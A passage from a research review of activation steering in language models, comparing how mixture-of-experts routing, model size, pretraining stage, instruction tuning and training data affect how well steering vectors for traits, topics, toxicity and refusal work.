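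RARE removes the part of the steering vector that the router responds to, leaving a vector with $Rv=0$. With eight experts, this removes at most 8 of Mixtral's 4,096 dimensions, so it needn't weaken the vector much. Routers in later layers can still respond to the steered layers' output, so RARE also runs the unsteered model and, at selected later layers, resets the part of the stream that the router responds to to its unsteered value. On six mixture-of-experts models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%. In a test of making models give a new answer to a factual question, success rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. These gains come from the whole method, including the best of five ways to compute the vector, so they don't measure how much the fixed routing contributed.

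Zhang and colleagues also found that routing depends mostly on what a request is about. It changed much more between coding and translation than when they changed only the manner of the reply. This suggests, though they did not test it, that keeping the original experts should do little harm when steering tone, but that text steered towards a new topic might need that topic's experts.

Researchers can also steer the router directly. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) raises the scores of chosen experts just above the highest score, so the model has to use them, and lowers the scores of others below the lowest. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) changes the scores of experts that several languages share. Neither method targets sentiment, topic or style.

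Chen and colleagues found that the largest activations in mixture-of-experts models were 14 to 23 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar size. A steering vector whose length suits an ordinary model could therefore be far too strong for a mixture-of-experts model from the same family.

### The same methods on 36 models

Most steering papers test a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) applied three published methods to many more models.

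DoLa is a form of logit steering meant to make answers more factual. It applies the logit lens to an earlier layer and subtracts the resulting log probabilities from those of the final layer, which favours words that became more probable late in the network. The original paper had tested only the first Llama family. When ten models were tested on TruthfulQA with the best settings for each, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. Five of the other models didn't change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%.

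The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym. A task vector is the activation from such a prompt, which replaces the model's own activation at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The table shows how often a vector reached a given share of the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

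| Share of five-example accuracy | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after trying every layer and strengths from 0.5 to 64, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of cases. Tuning still made a large difference, which supports the argument against a fixed strength.

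DoLa assumes factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In the models researchers examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers instead rose suddenly at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer does little to separate them. Function vectors assume a few attention heads encode the task. When Mistral 7B had to name capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving as more were added, up to 512.

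No difference in the models' number of layers or heads, vocabulary size, width, attention type, activation function or context length explained which models were hard to steer. Comparing OLMo versions from different stages of pretraining didn't explain it either.

Architecture may affect steering, but comparing model families can't isolate its effect because they also differ in training data and methods. For example, under the logit lens, Gemma 2 9B gives its top word a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers, unlike the other models. Gemma was also trained partly to imitate another model's predictions, and nobody can tell from the finished model whether its design or its training is responsible. The Mamba and BTLM comparison removes the difference in data, but it includes only one model of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from random variation between training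 runs.

### Does size make models harder to steer?

Studies of model size disagree. Macocco and colleagues found that as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6B to 8B to 14B parameters, activation steering became less effective, both for adding concepts and for reducing toxicity, while prompting became more effective. They suggest that larger models may have stronger biases that are harder to change. Fluency also rose with size. Part of that increase must come from larger models writing better, but an intervention that was weaker relative to the model's activations would also have less effect and leave the text more fluent.

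Hao and colleagues concluded that larger models resist damage from steering better. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that matched the target behaviour rose up to a steering strength of 2 and then fell. In the 70B model, it rose up to a strength of 6 and reached about the same peak. The 70B curve looks like the 8B curve stretched along the strength axis. Two equally sensitive models would also produce these curves if the steering vector were only a third as long relative to the residual stream in the larger model.

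Coherence, as scored by a judge model, also fell more slowly in the 70B model, but the MMLU results contradict the claim that this model is more resistant. At a strength of 2, vectors built from 89 examples lowered the 70B model's score by 8.4%, but slightly raised the 8B model's. Vectors built from a single pair lowered the 70B model's score by 60%, about twice the loss in the 8B model. These larger losses are also evidence against the idea that the 70B model was simply steered more weakly.

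Billa found the opposite trend in five Pythia models, which are useful for comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same data. As model size increased from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of concepts Billa could steer rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average increase in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Most of the improvement came before 2.8 billion parameters. But the task was to change a one-word answer, such as a continent, and larger models can answer more of these questions correctly. The trend may therefore reflect differences in factual recall more than differences in how the models respond to a steering vector.

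Wu, Zhao and Chen ran the widest study of size, covering 17 models from five families with up to 72 billion weights. They steered towards 24 concepts, such as Paris, and measured how much the log probability of words for the target rose relative to words for a matched concept, such as Tokyo. With raw vectors, a fixed layer and only the first token of the target word, steering seemed to get steadily stronger from Qwen3 0.6B to 14B. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend, so the unscaled vectors alone didn't cause it. With scaled vectors and a separately chosen layer and strength, the average effects were as follows:

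| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The slope is 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73 that reflects only the variation between concepts. An ordinary regression through the five averages in the table gives an interval from about −3.7 to 4.3, so a strong trend in either direction is still possible. The effect was also clearly positive in all five models with 24 to 72 billion weights, so steering still works in large models.

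Logit steering has no consistent trend with model size either. SWAI controlled reading level better on the larger of two Llama models, but controlled politeness slightly worse.

Differences between model families seem at least as large as any effect of size. Among models with 8 or 9 billion weights, Wu, Zhao and Chen measured effects of 7.0 in Ministral, 11.0 in Llama 3.1, 13.2 in Qwen3 and 21.0 in Gemma 2. The Qwen3 model is a base model and the other three are instruction-tuned, so this comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of training.

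## How training data and training stages affect steering

Comparing one model at different stages of training avoids the main problem with comparing model families, because the model's design stays the same throughout. Some developers make this possible by releasing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

### When steering starts to work

Two studies of pretraining checkpoints found that steering starts to work at very different points. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vector for anger had no notable effect on CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion weights, until 68% of the way through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports working vectors for character traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3 7B's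 pretraining.

The percentages exaggerate the gap because OLMo 3 trained on many more tokens. For OLMo 3, 0.22% of training is about 13 billion tokens. CrystalCoder's developers report about 1.4 trillion training tokens, so at 68% it had seen roughly 950 billion. The gap is therefore a factor of about 70 in tokens, compared with about 300 in percentages, and still needs explaining.

She and her colleagues used pairs of short scenarios, one for anger and one for another emotion, each followed by a phrase such as "The intensity of anger is:". They recorded the activations at the last token, took the difference within each pair, and used PCA to find the main direction of these differences. They then added this direction in the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated the anger in the model's replies, using a steered reply from the finished chat model as its example of a 10.

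Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the model write the contrasting texts itself. A prompt described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". GPT-4.1 mini rated the continuations, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence. They tested the resulting vectors on 20 neutral situations, with ten continuations of each.

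| | She and colleagues | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Six emotions | Malice, flattery, impoliteness, humour |
| Checkpoints | Briefly fine-tuned on dialogue | Unchanged |
| Texts behind the vector | Scenarios from ChatGPT | The model's own filtered continuations |
| Direction | First PCA component | Difference of means |
| Layers | Top ten | One, either 16 or 20 |
| Strength | 40 at every checkpoint | Fixed fraction of the stream's length |
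| Score | Rating relative to a late steered reply | Rating minus the unsteered rating |

The difference in strength is the most plausible explanation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the length of OLMo 3's residual stream vectors varied a lot between checkpoints, especially early ones, so they scaled the steering vector to it. Adding the same steering vector changes the direction of a longer residual stream vector less. With a fixed strength, steering could be too weak at one checkpoint and strong enough to ruin the text at another.

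Some of She and colleagues' examples show how much the steering settings matter. At strength 40, applying a happiness vector to the last seven layers of the finished chat model left its reply neutral, while applying it to the last eleven made the reply gushingly cheerful. The sudden start at 68% could be the point where one particular setting became strong enough. The paper is inconsistent about the strength, giving 40 in its method and about 10 for the Crystal models in its limitations.

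Filtering probably matters too. A very early checkpoint may process an angry scenario without representing much anger, and averaging such activations gives a poor vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues discard continuations that don't show the trait. Their method can't produce a vector until the model writes coherent text, so useful directions might exist earlier than 0.22%.

PCA could miss the direction the pairs share because it normally subtracts the average difference first. If two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), which is the difference of means. Once that is subtracted, PCA finds (0, 1), the direction along which the pairs disagree. Researchers can avoid this by skipping the subtraction or mixing the order within pairs. It may not have been a problem here, since She and colleagues report that the difference of means can give similar maps of how well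 the vectors align with activations, but they didn't compare how the two methods affect steering.

The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints because the base versions responded poorly in conversation. One answered an insult with a notice about a band's new album. Training on polite dialogue may make a model harder to steer towards anger, but every checkpoint received the same fine-tuning, so this alone wouldn't explain why steering began to work at later checkpoints. The amount of fine-tuning is unclear. The paper describes using a tenth of a dataset with 458 million tokens, but its listed settings would cover only about half a million.

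The choice of trait has some effect within each study. In CrystalCoder, anger and fear became steerable before surprise, disgust and sadness, which were still only weakly steerable at the end. In OLMo 3, steering towards malice reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable even after pretraining. But impoliteness, which is close to anger, was already fairly easy to steer at 21 billion tokens, so the choice of trait is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

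The early result is better evidence about when a usable direction exists, because a vector that works proves that there is one, while a failure may only mean that the vector was bad or its strength was wrong. In OLMo 3, random vectors and vectors from the same texts with shuffled labels had little effect, and the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls. Applying Moskvoretskii and colleagues' method to CrystalCoder's checkpoints would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

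However, a vector can count as "working" here even if its average effect is small. Even at the end of OLMo 3's pretraining, the standard malice vector raised the average malice rating only from 1.6 to 14.4 out of 100 across three kinds of prompt, and coherence averaged 56. A few continuations were very malicious, but many were hardly affected.

In a replication on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, steering already worked at the first available checkpoint, which comes at 1.4% of pretraining, after 210 billion tokens. This supports the view that steering starts to work early in pretraining, but can't show whether it works as early as 0.22%. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo 3, though the reason is unclear because the two models differ in their data, tokeniser and training recipe.

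Neither study supports using a model's response to prompts to predict whether steering vectors will work. Prompts could make CrystalCoder express anger at a point in training when the anger vector still had no effect. In OLMo 3, vectors from checkpoints that seldom showed a trait when prompted could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints.

### Does the direction stay the same?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from early OLMo 3 checkpoints to the finished instruction-tuned model. These vectors still steered it, and vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the direction for a trait and that later training mostly changes how strongly the model expresses it.

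The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. This is a lot of overlap in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. An early vector can therefore have an effect by pushing activations partly in the direction of the later one.

Several quite different directions can evidently bring out the same trait, so we can't conclude that training preserves a single direction for each trait. The researchers also built malice vectors from stories and from dialogues, and the similarities between the three kinds of vector were all below 0.5. Each vector still raised malice ratings on the other kinds of text, although one of these effects was not statistically significant.

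Apertus is a partial exception to the pattern. Malice vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens worked on the base model but had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version. Early vectors for flattery and impoliteness kept more of their effect after instruction tuning.

### What instruction tuning does

OLMo 3's developers trained the instruction-tuned model in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the probability of good example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was after SFT. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewarded answers that passed a program's check, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

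When Moskvoretskii and colleagues built a new vector at each training stage, SFT weakened steering only for impoliteness, perhaps because the example answers were polite. Steering towards malice and flattery weakened at DPO, and RLVR made little further difference. Vectors from pretraining checkpoints also weakened mainly at DPO, but they still steered the finished model.

Steering towards malice seemed to get stronger after SFT. The paper suggests that vectors are easier to build from instruction-tuned models, but this can't explain the increase for vectors that came from the base model. The change in prompt format could explain it, since only the tuned models received their prompts in a chat format. The drop at DPO is more convincing, because the models before and after it both used the chat format.

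Macocco and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and SmolLM3 and found the tuned versions much harder to steer. Steering the tuned models towards topics such as carrots barely raised the concept score. Their texts followed the prompt instead of the steered topic, and most were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Steering still reduced toxicity in the tuned models, though less than in the base models.

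Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, reached nearly the opposite verdict on base models. Clark's method trains a small change to the weights for each model instead of adding a fixed vector. It rotates and rescales the main directions in which selected weight matrices transform their inputs:

$$W'(\alpha)=U\,(S+\alpha\,\Delta S)\,R(\alpha)\,V^\top+W_{\text{rest}}$$

$U$, $S$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. Training finds adjustments $\Delta S$ and $R$ such that strengths of +1 and −1 shift the activations in opposite directions. The training prompts differ only in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest, and the test consists of yes/no questions about moral dilemmas.

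Clark's Steering F1 score subtracts the number of answers that change in the wrong direction from the number that change in the right direction. It also penalises changes to unrelated answers, such as a favourite colour. The table gives results for OLMo 3 7B, which has a second branch of training for step-by-step reasoning. The base model scored 0.0.

| Stage | Instruct branch | Reasoning branch |
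|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 6.4 |

These scores are all very low. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B, and its standard deviation between training runs was typically 5 to 7. Most of the differences in the table could therefore be noise. The reasoning model may be easier to steer than the instruct model, as Clark suggests, but showing this would take repeated runs at every stage.

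Steering can also change a model's answers and still score zero. For example, the score would be 0 if steering changed 5% of the answers in the right direction and 6% in the wrong one. Clark suggests that the base model scored zero because it can't follow instructions well enough, which is plausible for a test with yes/no answers.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Macocco and colleagues | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Clark |
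|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed vectors and linear maps | Fixed vector | Trained change to the weights |
| Target | Topics, less toxicity | Character traits | Honesty |
| Output | Up to 100 tokens of text | Up to 64 tokens of text | Yes or no |
| Measure | Rating from 0 to 2 | Change in a rating from 0 to 100 | Net changed answers |
| Base models | Steering works but harms fluency | Steering works for most traits | No net effect |
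| Instruction-tuned models | Little effect on topics | Weaker, mainly after DPO | Very small effect |

The clearest disagreement is over OLMo 3's base version, which responded to trait vectors but scored zero on Clark's test. Since the model was the same, something else must explain the difference. The trait-vector test had it continue a story about Alex, which base models do anyway, while Clark's test had it answer a dilemma with yes or no, which is closer to following an instruction. Clark's result is a reason not to use that test on base models, but it is weak evidence about whether their text can be steered.

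For instruction-tuned models, the steering target probably matters most. Macocco and colleagues tried to work an unrelated topic into an answer, as AxBench does, and the difference-of-means vector did poorly there too. But in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, the same kind of vector worked well on instruction-tuned models when the target was broad and fitted the question. A model asked to describe a place can do so rudely and still follow the request, but it usually fails to follow it if it writes about carrots instead.

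Steering strength may also have contributed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose it separately for instruction-tuned models. On Apertus, they raised it from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness and from 0.2 to 0.5 for flattery, relative to the length of the residual stream. This shows that much stronger steering can work on tuned models and may be necessary. The instruction-tuned models steered by Macocco and colleagues remained almost perfectly fluent, which suggests that they could have been steered harder before the text broke down.

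Another possible reason is that tuned models are often more certain of their next word. The same increase in the logit of "carrot" adds less to its probability if training has already made the word very unlikely. This would apply to logit steering too, but none of the three studies tests it. Measuring the logit changes that steering causes in both versions of a model could show whether tuning reduces those changes or only their effect on the output.

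Instruction tuning makes some targets harder to steer towards, but it doesn't make models resistant to steering in general. The evidence suggests but doesn't establish that DPO in particular reduces steerability. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a reduction with fixed vectors, and Clark's scores fell at the DPO stage in both branches. But both results come from OLMo 3, where DPO always follows SFT and uses its own data. Training copies of one SFT model on different preference pairs would show whether the reduction comes from DPO itself or only from the kind of answers preferred in the data.

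### Steering first and training afterwards

Steering can also come before further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) builds steering for short answers into the weights of several models, then trains them further. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the steered models' answers averaged 59 tokens, compared with 96 for unsteered models with the same training. The effect persisted less consistently after further supervised fine-tuning, and one model, SOLAR 10.7B, returned to its original answer length.

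*Painless Activation Steering* (2025) compares Vicuna 7B with a version that had received further SFT on TruthfulQA. When both were steered, they performed about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove that the extra fine-tuning had no effect. The fine-tuning and the steering also had the same aim, so the result doesn't show what happens when their aims conflict.

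### Does it help if the property is common in the training data?

How often a language model has seen a style in training may not affect how easily it can be steered towards that style. In the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the effect of a steering vector depends on how much more probable a word is in contexts with the target concept than in other contexts, but not on how many such contexts the training data contains. Rare and common concepts with the same word probabilities would therefore be equally steerable.

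That model assumes perfect learning, but a real language model may not learn a clear direction for something rare in its training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The more often the two terms occurred together in the pretraining data, the better a linear map could represent the relation. The connection was strong enough that they could estimate from a trained model how often a term appeared in its pretraining data.

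This is a correlation, and facts that occur often may be easier to learn for other reasons. The finding about capitals also may not carry over to sentiment or style, because a fact links two particular terms, while almost any words can express a cheerful tone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice becomes steerable before humour because it is simpler and more common online, but they didn't count how often either occurs in OLMo 3's data.

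*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) comes closest to a controlled experiment. It trains a series of models with different amounts of toxic text. The models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal representation of it was less entangled with other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them.

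Less entanglement between directions could allow stronger steering before side effects become a problem. If the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction for some useful property, moving an activation by 4 along the first also moves it by 2 along the second. With a similarity of 0.1, the unwanted change is only 0.4.

The results suggest that steerability can fall again when the training data contains too much toxic text. The experiment tested only toxicity, which is an unusual target because developers often filter toxic text out of training data. It doesn't show that adding more formal or cheerful text would make a model easier to steer towards formality or cheerfulness.

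### The data behind the vector

Training data affects which directions a model has. It can also be the source of a steering vector, in which case it affects how well a researcher finds those directions. For example, a model might have an excellent direction for formality that a researcher misses by using a badly chosen set of texts.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) build steering vectors from the same data used to fine-tune the model. They use Tülu 3 8B, whose developers published that data, and study only whether the model declines or answers a request. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations for 128 examples of declining and 128 of answering. For comparison, they also steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tülu but isn't known to have trained on any of the datasets.

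The measure is the share of prompts on which at least one tested strength produces the target behaviour in readable text, averaged over both directions of steering. A score of 1 means every prompt had at least one strength that worked, though that strength may differ between prompts.

| Source of the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
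| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot, included examples | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, left-out examples | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Vectors from Tülu's own training data scored higher on average than the others on both models, by 0.066 on Tülu and 0.090 on Llama. If the advantage came from Tülu having trained on the data, it should have been smaller or absent on Llama, so there is no sign of a benefit from having trained on the examples. Tülu's scores are so close to 1 that they leave little room for improvement, however, which may have reduced its advantage somewhat.

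The two sets of CoCoNot examples are the cleanest comparison, because they come from the same source and only one was part of Tülu's training. They worked equally well on Tülu. The averages also depend heavily on Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the advantage of Tülu's own training data on Tülu falls from 0.066 to 0.012.

Bodin and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They assume that the activations have an elliptical distribution and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the ellipse's axes perfectly separates the two kinds of example. By symmetry, the means of the two groups then differ only along that axis, so the difference of means is perpendicular to the boundary and gives the shortest path across it.

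The argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on the model having trained on the examples, so any other dataset with the same geometry would give an equally good direction. The argument also doesn't show that the model's behaviour changes at the boundary between the two groups of examples.

Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on. This is called membership inference, and it uses signs such as an unusually high probability for the example's answer. If half the candidates are real training examples, and the method selects 80% of these but only 10% of the rest, then eight ninths of the selected examples are real. If the non-training examples shift the average in a consistent way, and selection doesn't change the average within either group, selection reduces the error in the average to 22% of its original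 size.

On Tülu, vectors from the highest-ranked examples scored only 0.009 to 0.014 above those from random examples, and the 95% interval for the best vector's gain included zero. On Llama, they did worse than vectors from random examples, in one case scoring 0.489 compared with 0.943. The ranking partly reflects how closely an answer resembles the model's usual style, and selecting for that resemblance can make the two groups of examples harder to tell apart.

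The practical lesson is to choose texts that contrast clearly in the target property, whether or not the model was trained on them. The test covers only one behaviour, one layer and two models built on the same base model, so the lesson may not apply to sentiment, topic or style.

A proper test would need to vary the pretraining data and the texts used to build the steering vector separately. Researchers could pretrain several copies of a small model on data that differs only in how much formal text it contains, with more than one training run for each amount. They could steer every copy with vectors built from the same set of texts, then repeat this with other sets. Comparing the copies at equal quality of generated text would show whether the frequency of formal text in pretraining matters, and comparing the sets would show how much the result depends on the texts used to build the vector.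 The toxicity experiment covers part of the first comparison and *Genesis Steering* covers part of the second, but neither covers sentiment, topic or style.
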